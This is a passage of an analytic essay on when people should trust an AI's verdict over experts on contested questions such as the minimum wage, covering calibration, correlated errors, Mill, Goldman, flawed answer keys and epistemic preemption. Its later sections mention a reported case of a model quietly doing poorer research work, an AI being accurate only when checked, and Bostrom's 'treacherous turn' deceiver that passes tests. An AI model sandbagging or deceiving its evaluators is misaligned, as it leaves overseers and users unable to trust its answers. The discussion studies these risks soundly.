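In the first case, the AI makes half as many mistakes as the experts, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. It is right 95% of the time overall but only 68% of the time when it disagrees with them. Anyone forced to choose between them should side with the AI, but with 68% confidence, not 95%. That figure depends on how the two error rates compare. If the AI were wrong on only 10 questions in 1,000 and the experts still on 100, it would be right in about 92% of the disagreements.

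The second case is closer to a contested question. The AI again leads by five percentage points, but the AI and the experts are both wrong much more often, and when they disagree, the AI is right only 56% of the time. A high overall score can hide this weakness. If a tenth of all questions are contested, an AI could be right on 75% of those and about 97% of the rest and still score 95% overall. On the contested tenth, the third premise of the fallibility argument may well be true, since people who read a good balanced answer might do as well as the AI.

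The third case has the same error rates as the first, but most of the AI's mistakes are also the experts' mistakes. The AI contradicts the experts half as often as in the first case, and when it does, it is right 86% of the time. But their agreement is weaker evidence, because when they agree they are wrong about once in 23 questions, compared with about once in 170 in the first case. A user who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation of the experts' view would be far too confident.

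It is plausible that language models share some errors with human experts, because they learn from human writing, including experts' writing. There is clearer evidence that models share errors with one another. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between individual human forecasters' errors. Spiro also found that the pattern of the models' errors across subjects strongly resembled that of human forecasters on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release. But this finding rested on five subjects, and the resemblance vanished for questions resolved later, so it is weak evidence that models share human errors.

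Asking several models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if the models are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

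### Saying how likely it is

Fallibility is a good reason for an AI to lower its stated confidence, but not to withhold its estimate, because it can say how likely it is to be wrong. "There is a 70% chance that this rise would eliminate less than 1% of low-wage jobs" is a verdict. If the AI is calibrated, the user learns from it which way the evidence points and that three out of ten such claims will turn out false. In the first case in the table, an AI with nothing else to go on should lower its confidence from 95% to 68% when it learns that the experts disagree.

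The obvious reply is that users may hear "70%" as "yes." The Brier score, on which lower is better, shows how much this matters. Consider three people who read many verdicts of 70% from a calibrated AI:

- Carla believes each claim to 70%. Her average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- Dev ignores the AI and stays at 50%. His score is 0.25.
- Elif rounds every 70% up to certainty. She is exactly right 70% of the time and completely wrong 30% of the time, so her score is 0.30.

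Elif would have been better off hearing no verdict and staying at 50%. A user who rounds up to certainty does better than one who stays at 50% only when the honest probability is above 75%. At 95%, rounding up hardly matters (0.05 instead of 0.0475). So the reply is strong when the honest probability is 56% or 68%, as in the first two cases above, and very weak when the AI has good grounds for 95%. Greater reliability weakens the reply only on questions where the AI can justifiably become more certain.

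Dev is also an idealized reader of balanced answers. Real people lean one way, often too confidently. After hearing both sides, participants in the COVID-19 experiment had a Brier score of 0.231, only slightly better than Dev's.

Recent experiments give some support to the worry about Elif. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers were marked as high-confidence, for example with "85%," and others as low-confidence, for example with "30%." On a five-point scale, accuracy ratings averaged 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. A user who took 30% literally would think the answer was probably wrong, yet the average rating for low-confidence answers was still on the "accurate" side of the scale. In interviews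 with eight other users, some understood a percentage as the chance of being right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's certainty had a similarly small effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. Without an explanation, their confidence averaged 5.88 out of 7 when the AI was fairly certain and 5.68 when it wasn't.

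Expressing a probability in words is no safer than giving a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people attach quite different probabilities to the same expression, so they can misunderstand even a perfectly accurate prediction.

But people don't completely ignore expressions of doubt. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants were more likely to move away from the AI's position when it hedged. On the factual claims, where the AI was always right, this was the opposite of Elif's mistake. How the AI expresses doubt also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors, while one overall rating made them less sure of their own final answers. A single probability for the whole claim, with a sentence on what could make it wrong, is closer to the overall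 rating. None of these experiments used contested political questions, on which people may treat a low number as permission to keep believing what they already believe.

The fallibility argument, then, gives a developer good reason to be careful about how an AI states its confidence. It supports withholding the verdict only if users round up so badly that they would be better off without it, and researchers can test whether they do. (Whether the AI is calibrated in the first place is hard to check on questions that never resolve.)

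### Mill's four grounds

The idea that fallible judges should let people hear all sides owes much of its standing to Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which gives four grounds for free discussion in its second chapter. A silenced opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth. If the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it. In time, they may also no longer understand what it means.

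Mill was arguing against silencing opinions, and an AI that gives a verdict silences nobody. He writes that feeling sure of a doctrine is not an assumption of infallibility. He objects to deciding the question for other people "without allowing them to hear what can be said on the contrary side." An AI that says a wage rise will probably cause few job losses, and then gives Neumark's reasons for expecting more, lets people hear the contrary side. A one-word answer to someone who will never look further comes closer to what Mill objects to, although the user remains free to ask for the other side. Mill also wanted the participants in a debate to believe their opinions and defend them as well as they could, rather than be neutral.

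The first ground loses force as reliability rises, because the more often an AI is right, the less likely it is that the view it rejects is true. But Mill also argues that we may rely on an opinion only because others have been free to attack it and have failed, and high reliability doesn't remove this part of his argument. He says that even Newton's physics, which Einstein later showed needed correcting, would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. On this view, an AI's good record gives people no reason to stop challenging its verdicts, because the record is evidence only as long as they keep trying to find mistakes. Such challenges matter most when the AI and the experts share an error, since a dissenter whom both reject may then be the only one who is right.

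Mill's argument from partial truth weakens more slowly. He thought that in most disputes the two sides "share the truth between them." The minimum wage may be such a case, if job losses are near zero in most states and real in some, or if most employers keep their workers while a few close. A yes or no answer would then leave out part of the truth, however reliably the AI picked the better of the two. This is a stronger objection to crude verdicts than to verdicts in general, because an AI could say "little effect on average, but losses where local wages are low" if the evidence showed that. Mill expected the need for opposing parties to end at a stage of intellectual advancement that seemed to him "at an incalculable distance." He thought few minds were capacious and impartial enough to combine the two sides without a struggle between opponents. An AI with that ability would weaken this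 argument too, but it would have to do more than score well on yes/no questions.

The last two grounds don't depend on reliability, because in them Mill assumes that the accepted opinion is true. However true it is, he writes, people who don't discuss it fully and often will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth." *Truth, Discussion and Free Speech in On Liberty II* explains that he values free discussion for its connection to knowledge, in a demanding sense that requires more than true belief. Mill writes that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," so someone who learns from an AI that a wage rise costs few jobs, and can't say why anyone thinks otherwise, has a true belief but not what Mill would call knowledge.

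Mill makes an exception for mathematics, where "all the argument is on one side" and students can learn a proof without hearing objections to it. But on contested empirical questions, finding the truth requires weighing conflicting reasons. Even in natural science, he says, we don't understand our opinion until we know why the rival explanation fails.

A more reliable AI could make dead dogma more common by settling disputes that used to keep people thinking. Mill foresaw the general problem but didn't think it was a reason to keep disputes open. He says that as mankind improves, the number of doctrines nobody doubts will increase, and that human well-being can almost be measured by that number. He considered the loss of opponents a real drawback, but not enough to outweigh the benefit of agreement. He wanted teachers to find a substitute that would make the difficulties of a question as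 vivid to learners as a determined opponent would.

An AI could play that opponent on request, for almost any question. Mill might have objected that people should hear arguments from those who really believe them, although he also says that where an important truth has no opponents, we should imagine some and give them the strongest case we can. His remedy requires people to learn the reasons on both sides, but it lets the teacher say which side is right. It would favor withholding the AI's verdict only if people who see the verdict stop reading before they reach the reasons. "I don't know" nearly disappeared among people with access to AI, which suggests that some of them would stop early.

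## How anyone could know that an AI is more reliable than the experts

The comparison between verdicts and balanced answers assumed that the AI's reliability was known. In practice someone has to measure it, and most of the people who need to know it can't check the AI's answers themselves. A user who asks which side is right about the minimum wage, for example, is asking because they can't tell.

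The same difficulty arises with human experts. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the problem its modern form. A novice hears two people who both claim expertise contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field that are solid enough to judge between them, and won't become an expert before having to decide. Goldman thinks the novice can still sometimes have good reason to believe one over the other, and he lists five kinds of evidence:

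1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the rival
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the two by people who can judge expertise, including credentials
4. signs of interest or bias
5. past track records

One of the two could be an AI, as in the earlier example where the AI predicted job losses of 4% and a panel of economists expected almost none.

### Goldman's evidence when one expert is an AI

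A novice can rarely settle such a dispute by following the arguments, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning only specialists can judge whether they are true. But if one side rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers are poor evidence of expertise, because well-coached witnesses give them too. Language models answer quickly and smoothly on nearly every subject, including those they get wrong. They will also argue, often persuasively, for whichever side someone assigns them, as they did in the COVID-19 experiment. An AI's success in a debate is therefore better evidence that it argues well than that its position is right.

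Agreement from other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent, and Goldman shows why with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the wage rise would eliminate less than 1% of low-wage jobs. Learning that expert X believes H should change the novice's odds on H by the factor

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If expert Y agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

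P(Y believes H | X does, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H is false).

Suppose the first factor is 3, so X's opinion moves the novice from 50% to 75%. If Y is as good as X and fully independent, the second factor is also 3, and the novice should move to 90%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the factor is 1 and the novice should stay at 75%. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, who add nothing to the guru's credibility however many there are.

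A thousand copies of one AI model are such followers. Models from different companies are only partly independent, since they share many of their errors. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that his formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption. A follower might choose a guru carefully enough that the choice itself is some evidence, but a copy of a model makes no such choice.

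To illustrate bias, Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI has an advantage here because it works without social or economic pressure. A model has no career to protect, but the company that trains it has customers, investors and governments to please, and can shape the model's answers about taxes or vaccines. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole discipline is especially hard for a novice to detect, because other experts will confirm the error. Models trained on much the same text could also share a bias.

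Goldman argues that credentials are also a form of agreement, because established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the authorities consider fundamental. An AI's credentials are its test scores, and when experts wrote the answers, a high score likewise means that the AI agrees with them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an astronomer can predict it now, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right, before others can answer them, must have some special knowledge or method. The novice can recognize this without understanding any astronomy.

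### When experts write the answer key

If economists write the answer key to a test of 100 yes/no questions and get ten of them wrong, an AI that answers every question correctly scores 90. An AI that has learned to answer as economists do, mistakes included, scores 100, and so do any economists who share those mistakes. Such a test can show that an AI is nearly as reliable as the people who wrote the key, but not that it is more reliable.

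The best recent illustration is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which collected 50 unpublished research problems from physics specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighboring specialties considerably longer. In one, the solver has to find a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. Nearly all the answers are numbers that are hard to guess and that a program can grade. Five AI agents attempted the whole set without human hints, once with web access and once without.

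With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access, both solved 46.

The researchers at first thought that Astra had failed on several more problems. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they learned that the physicists' own solutions contained subtle errors. Astra's answers matched every corrected solution. The only problem it still missed, which no agent solved, asks for an equation that would produce a given curve and involves some wordplay.

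If the researchers had trusted their answer key, they would have marked some of the AI's best answers wrong. They could correct the key because a physicist who sees a rival answer can recheck the calculation and find the mistake. An economist who sees a rival estimate of job losses can also recheck the work, but may find only a choice of comparison that the AI would have made differently, and may stand by that choice.

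Because the rechecking began with disagreements, it would also have missed any error that Astra and a physicist shared. Two solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong number unless they make the same mistake. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the answer key may not have been fully independent of the systems it was used to grade.

Errors in answer keys are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six widely used physics tests and traced 194 errors to the tests' own questions and answers, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the model. In one case, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The figures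 aren't strictly comparable, because the reviewers also removed flawed questions.

The problem is older than today's language models. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an 11-month study of how managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools. The developers had reported high accuracy, measured mostly against the judgments of expert radiologists. All five tools disappointed in the hospital's own trials, and the managers began to examine how those judgments had been made. For one breast cancer tool, the experts had assessed each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, which would be malpractice in real care. The managers also realized that, without a biopsy or a long follow-up, they often couldn't tell whether the radiologists were right. When a tool and a radiologist disagreed, either could therefore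 be wrong.

### Ways round the answer key

One way to find out is to test the AI and the experts on questions whose answers later become known, as in Goldman's eclipse example. ForecastBench does this kind of testing, and the best AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters on it. To show that an AI is better than the experts, researchers have to look at the questions on which the two disagree, and they may need many of them. In the first invented case in the previous section, the AI was right in 68% of its disagreements with the experts. Researchers would need about 60 resolved disagreements to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and a little over 400 questions to find that many disagreements. In the harder case, where the AI was right in only 56% of disagreements, they would need about 540 disagreements, or about 1,350 questions. Election forecasters can collect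 that many in time, but hardly any questions about the effects of economic policies are ever resolved.

Chandra and colleagues mention that AI agents have also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Problems. Nobody has to trust the source of a machine-checked proof, but a proof only establishes what follows from its assumptions. An AI could prove that a minimum wage raises employment in a certain model of the labor market, and economists would still have to find out whether California's labor market resembles the model.

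Tests of logical consistency can expose an AI's errors even on questions that are never settled. If an AI gives a 70% chance that a wage rise would eliminate less than 1% of low-wage jobs, and in another conversation a 45% chance that it would eliminate 1% or more, at least one estimate must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Testers can also word the same yes/no question in two ways, or have users with opposite politics ask it. If the AI contradicts itself on 20% of the questions, at least 10% of its answers must be wrong, because one answer in each contradictory pair is false. Testers can therefore tell, without an answer key, that at most 90% of its answers are right. They can't set a minimum this way, because false beliefs can also be consistent, as in some conspiracy theories.

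Another approach is to have the AI predict the results of finished but unpublished studies. The AI can't have read the results, and the studies can be about subjects that remain in dispute. However, a study's result is only what one method produced. An AI might correctly predict that Dube's next paper will find almost no job losses and that Neumark's will find some. That would show that it understands both research programs, but not which is right. The test would be more informative if the two sides agreed on a study's design in advance and promised to accept the result.

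Researchers have also proposed letting two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. This is a version of Goldman's contest of arguments, and it depends on lies being harder to defend than truths against an equally skilled opponent. In the experiments in the previous section, hearing both sides made people more accurate, but only to about 70% at best, and a judge who is right that often can't certify that an AI is right 95% of the time. Using weaker AI models as judges doesn't yet solve this problem, because Carro and colleagues found that these models, unlike people, did not correct their judgments through debate. The researchers also needed questions with known answers to find out whether debate helped.

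On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes prediction markets in which AIs bet against one another. Companies can tune their models to do well on tests, but an AI that keeps winning money from the others has shown that it predicts better than they do. People could also use the market price instead of relying on any one company's system. The market would help expose a bias that only one AI has, but if all the AIs shared an error, none would bet against it and the price would suggest high confidence in the wrong answer. Markets also work only for questions that are eventually settled, because they have to pay the winners.

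### From resolving questions to contested ones

Even if an AI has passed every one of these tests, believing its verdict on the minimum wage still requires extrapolating from questions that get settled to one that never will be. More forecasting data can't show whether that extrapolation is sound, because forecasts can be scored only on questions that get settled.

There are reasons to expect an AI to be somewhat less reliable on contested questions than on forecasts that can be checked. Developers can train an AI on resolved forecasts and correct its mistakes, but on a contested question they can only reward answers that people like or that experts endorse. Forecasting also takes different skills, since predicting next year's employment doesn't require deciding how much of it to attribute to a law. Even within physics, strong results on well-defined problems have not carried over to open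 ones. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them. Chandra and colleagues think that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when they get stuck.

But human experts face the same gap. Nobody has been able to check an economist's record on the causal effects of minimum wages, because nobody has the true answers to check it against. The gap is a reason to be less confident in everyone's verdict, and doesn't by itself favor the economist over the AI. People do have more experience of how human experts go wrong, which may favor the economist. Lange points out that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt, so users have fewer signs that something is wrong.

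The best test would use questions that experts once disputed and later settled, such as whether bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Current models' training data includes the answers, so the test would need models trained only on texts written before the dispute was settled. If those models more often gave the eventually accepted answer than experts at the time did, that would be direct evidence of their reliability on disputed questions. The test would still leave out unsettled disputes, which may be harder.

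### Alexander and the AI treaty

Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that the United States and China would agree to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers to enforce the treaty. FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People in his movement had recently put much of their money and energy into securing such a treaty. He rejected the forecasts because he thought the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He also admitted that it looked bad to reject AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

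Lange lists four grounds for withholding deference from an AI, and they allow a closer look at the case:

- *The question lies outside the AI's tested domain.* This is partly true. Forecasters are often tested on whether countries will go to war within a year, but not on treaties of a new type about a new technology.
- *There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.* Top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. That doesn't show that they underestimate diplomacy.
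- *An equally reliable authority disagrees.* Alexander notes that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did, but he cites no expert who gives the treaty better odds.
- *The user has evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider.* He mentions none.

Another reason for caution, which Alexander doesn't give, is that scores like those in the forecasting comparisons are a poor measure of accuracy on very small probabilities. Suppose a type of event really has a 5% chance and a system always gives it 1%. Its expected Brier score is only (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 worse than if it gave 5%, about a tenth of the lead that superforecasters once had over the best models. A system could therefore match superforecasters overall and still be wrong by a factor of five about rare events. Detecting that error would take on the order of a hundred comparable cases,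 and there are fewer AI treaties than that. The second forecast also adds little to the first, because such systems usually run on the same few companies' models.

So Alexander had good reason to doubt that the figure was precisely 1% or 2.2%, but much less reason to keep whatever higher figure he started with. Doubt about a forecaster's range should make a person less sure in both directions. He could check his own motives by asking whether he would have dismissed a forecast of 60% from the same systems. Rivals rarely make treaties that restrict a valuable technology, which anyone can see without an AI, so a low number was the natural starting point. He could also have accepted the forecast and kept supporting the campaign, because raising the chances of a valuable enough treaty from 1% to 2% may be worth a lot of money.

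A person can reasonably refuse to accept an AI's forecast if they can name a relevant difference between the question and those behind the AI's track record, and if they would have raised that difference whatever the forecast was. A conflict between the forecast and their own beliefs doesn't count as a relevant difference.

### Finding the truth and reporting it

An AI that can find the truth may not report it. OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that one of its models had done poorer work on some research tasks without indicating this. A track record measures both abilities, because an AI scores well only if it finds the right answer and gives it. But an AI might be accurate when it expects someone to check its answers and less accurate when it doesn't, and nobody can check its answers to contested questions.

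Could any evidence show that an AI was honest if it were clever enough to hide dishonesty? Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* of a "treacherous turn," in which an AI with harmful goals behaves well under testing until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this warning to skeptical theism, the view that suffering which looks pointless is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Critics of skeptical theism reply that this argument proves too much, because if anything we see might serve a hidden purpose, we can't trust our moral judgment about a child in agony either.

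Danaher thinks Bostrom's warning about AI has the same structure as skeptical theism. If good behavior might always be part of a deception too deep for us to detect, no amount of it is evidence that an AI is safe. An AI could also hide how capable it is, so even existing systems might be deceiving us. Danaher describes two possible responses without choosing between them. We could reject this conclusion as absurd and go back to trusting careful tests, or we could accept it, in which case we should be even more worried than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether. Danaher notes that this skepticism applies only to conclusions about AIs, whereas skeptical theism threatens beliefs about nearly everything.

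The argument carries over from safe behavior to true answers, since a dishonest AI could build an excellent record and then use it to mislead people on a question that mattered. Suppose that before any testing, someone thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI is honest, an 8% chance that it is a clumsy deceiver and a 2% chance that it is a perfect one. Tests catch nine out of ten clumsy deceivers and no perfect ones. If the AI passes, the chance that it is honest rises to 90 / (90 + 0.8 + 2), or about 97%. The tests are useful, but they don't help rule out a perfect deceiver, and the chance that the AI is one rises slightly. Even tests that caught every clumsy deceiver could not raise the chance of honesty above 90/92, or about 98%.

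Evidence can thus still raise trust in an AI that might be deceiving people undetectably, but only up to a limit. That limit depends on how likely a perfect deceiver was to begin with, which tests of behavior can't determine. If the starting chance was 2%, the limit hardly matters. Someone who thinks that a superintelligence would be as likely to be a perfect deceiver as to be honest can never become more than 50% confident that it is honest, and for that person Danaher's more alarming reading is correct. In either case, suspicion of deception matters most on contested questions and doesn't affect answers that people can verify without trusting the AI, such as proofs.

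### Does people's trust follow reliability?

Even good evidence of reliability helps only if people respond to it. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic aims for people's trust in AI to depend on whether that trust is warranted. With simple machines, this happens almost automatically. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long it will take to finish. Its owner can compare the prediction with the clock and soon learns to discount it.

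People can do the same with chatbots, but in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants did so only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the minimum wage, people have nothing like a clock to check answers against, so they have to judge reliability some other way.

People may judge an AI's reliability by the reasoning it displays. Many chatbots show a chain of thought (text that resembles step-by-step thinking) or a summary of one. Lack and colleagues cite research showing that this text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and other work in which an explanation increased trust even when its content was random. Their paper is conceptual, with no new experiment, and they say that displayed reasoning need not increase deference. They argue that it makes a system look like the kind of thing that can reason, and that an impression of superior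 expertise then leads people to defer. They report that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the sources.

Claims that AI outperforms experts can mislead. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that, among studies claiming AI had beaten clinicians, only a tiny fraction had a design that could support the claim. A patient learns no more about reliability from a headline about such a study than from a confident tone.

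They conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models to explain their outputs. That would go too far for contested questions, because it would also take away the arguments that Goldman's novice needs. A user can check little in an AI's account of how it reached its answer. But an economist who distrusts the AI can rerun the numbers to check a claim that the estimate changes sign when California and New York are given less weight.

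## Whether people should replace their own reasons with the AI's judgment

Suppose an AI has an excellent record on employment questions, and its verdict on the minimum wage contradicts what a user believes. The user has a few reasons for their belief, perhaps the textbook argument about supply and demand and the memory of a diner that closed after the last increase. They could set those reasons aside and believe the AI's conclusion. Philosophers call this preemption, because the authority's judgment replaces the user's own reasons. Or they could follow the total evidence view and weigh the AI's verdict together with their own reasons, even if the verdict weighs far more.

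Philosophers developed both views with human experts in mind. Preemption applies only to an epistemic authority, a source much better placed than oneself to find the truth in some domain, so it can apply to an AI only if an AI can be such an authority.

### Can an AI be an epistemic authority?

Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. The source must be in a substantially better position than the person on some subject, the person must correctly believe this, and the source must be able and prepared to help the person reach a goal such as a true belief. Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority* that someone who is right 80% of the time isn't normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. An AI only slightly more reliable than experts would therefore be an authority for most of the public, but not for those experts.

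This definition doesn't require the source to believe or understand anything, but some philosophers think it should. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires intellectual abilities and a kind of understanding that AI systems lack. In their view, an AI can at most be part of an expert, when a person uses it so successfully that the two form a hybrid agent. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models don't deserve the respect due to an authority if they are "bullshit machines," which produce text without regard to whether it is true, or if they can't take responsibility for their outputs.

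Mizrahi argues against the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who noticed that people deal with language models much as novices deal with experts, even though the models, on the usual view, have no beliefs. Hauswald saw three ways to resolve this: deny that the models are authorities, credit them with beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. Hauswald chose the third. On the new account, a person defers to a language model by treating its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to be believed, and this is appropriate if the outputs are reliably related to the truth.

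The best argument for this functional account is that people already rely on things that understand nothing. Lack and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which people trust to do long division even though it has no grasp of arithmetic. Much the same applies to "bullshit machines," which have no regard for the truth. If such a machine still got 95 questions out of 100 right, a user who ignored it would end up with more false beliefs. Hauswald's reply to Mizrahi, "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?", appeared in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in early 2026.

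But Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's account would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. The rings are good evidence, but when a drought has left one out, they don't show that it is missing. A person who understands labor markets, by contrast, may notice that a new question differs from the ones they have got right before. Such understanding matters on contested questions because everyone has to extrapolate from a record on settled ones. But this objection is a reason to doubt that an AI's reliability extends beyond the questions it was tested on, so better evidence of reliability could answer it.

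The argument from responsibility is different because even perfect accuracy would not answer it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) holds that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This has some force, since a human expert who misleads people can lose a reputation or a license and so has a reason to take care. Taken literally, however, it means that even a system with a perfect record gives nobody a reason to believe its verdicts until someone takes responsibility for them, which is hard to accept. A company could also meet the condition by taking responsibility for its AI's verdicts. The argument therefore supports making companies liable for wrong verdicts more than it supports withholding verdicts.

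Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert. Bell suspects that there may be no fact of the matter about what an epistemic authority is, and suggests reasoning about an AI as if it were a human witness unless some difference between them affects the question at hand. This is enough for a user who wants to know what to believe about the minimum wage, because they need to know only how good the AI's verdicts are as evidence.

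### The track-record argument for preemption

Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption mainly for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski made it central to the debate about belief in a 2012 book. In her version, the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" and doesn't merely join them. Her main argument goes back to Raz. With an AI as the authority, it runs:

1. The AI gets more questions of this kind right than the user does.
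2. A user who adopts the AI's answer every time makes only the AI's mistakes.
3. A user who departs from the AI's answer whenever their own reasons seem strong enough swaps some of its answers for their own, which are more often wrong.
4. So the user does best by giving their own reasons no weight.

Suppose the AI gets 95 yes/no questions out of 100 right, the user gets 70 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 32 questions, and the AI will be right on 28 or 29 of those. If the user overrides the AI on ten of the 32, chosen no better than at random, they can expect about eight fewer right answers than if they had always followed it.

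In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz explains how the argument extends to degrees of confidence. If an authority is 78% confident of a claim, and a layperson who doubts the claim also gives weight to their own reasons, the layperson will end up below 78%. Since the authority is assumed to be more likely to have the right figure, giving even a little weight to one's own reasons seems to make one less likely to have it.

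A user could defer to the AI except when they are sure it is wrong. Jennifer Lackey, a leading critic of preemption, has argued that such a policy would work better than always following the authority. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and that their certainty often comes from not knowing the subject. For example, someone may be sure that a higher minimum wage must destroy jobs because they have never heard of employers with market power.

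Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a more limited form of preemption, for a different reason. In *Epistemic Authority*, they argue that an authority's belief normally comes from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence, so learning what the authority believes undercuts that evidence. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann illustrates undercutting with a man called Fred, who sees some widgets that look red and then learns from a trustworthy colleague that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but Fred can no longer use their look as evidence. Similarly, if an AI has already weighed the textbook argument about supply and demand and still predicts few job losses, the user can't count that argument against the prediction as if the AI hadn't considered it.

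On this view, the authority's judgment replaces a layperson's reasons only if those reasons belong to the authority's domain and the layperson has no reason to think the authority ignored them. Grundmann uses the domain limit to deal with absurd verdicts. Suppose five friends share a dinner bill of €242, and one of them works out that each owes €450. The others can reject this without expertise, because a share can't be larger than the total. A user could reject an AI's prediction that a wage rise would eliminate 120% of low-wage jobs in the same way.

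Grundmann warns, however, that a true claim can sound absurd to a layperson. If someone tied a rope tightly around the equator and then made it 12 meters longer, it would hang about 1.9 meters above the ground all the way round, but most people would guess that it stayed almost flat against the ground. People should expect an AI that is more reliable than the experts to reach conclusions like this now and then, and a user who rejects everything that sounds wrong will reject the conclusions that could teach them the most.

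### Objections to preemption, and whether AI makes them worse

Lange argues that every standard objection to preemption is stronger when the authority is an AI, but this is truer of some objections than others.

*The authority may lack the user's evidence.* Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who carefully worked out a route as a trainee pilot. His instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called it nonsense and told him to take a different route, without giving a reason. Bocheński followed him, though his own calculations may well have been good and the instructor had probably not considered them. How much this matters depends on what the user is asking about. In Popowicz's examples, a layperson asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles has nothing useful to add, but a patient knows things about their own symptoms that the doctor doesn't. Someone asking about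 the minimum wage in general is like the layperson, while a café owner asking about their own town is closer to the patient.

Constantin and Grundmann's second limit already lets the café owner keep any reason that the authority seems to have ignored. Jäger reports that they also claim a question leaves the authority's domain once a layperson has an equally good way of answering it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it, the layperson may trust their eyes. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would then lose authority even when the layperson does see the comet. The simpler exemption for ignored evidence avoids this problem. Lange worries that users will assume an AI has already considered whatever they know, which would lead them to forget the exemption but wouldn't make it wrong.

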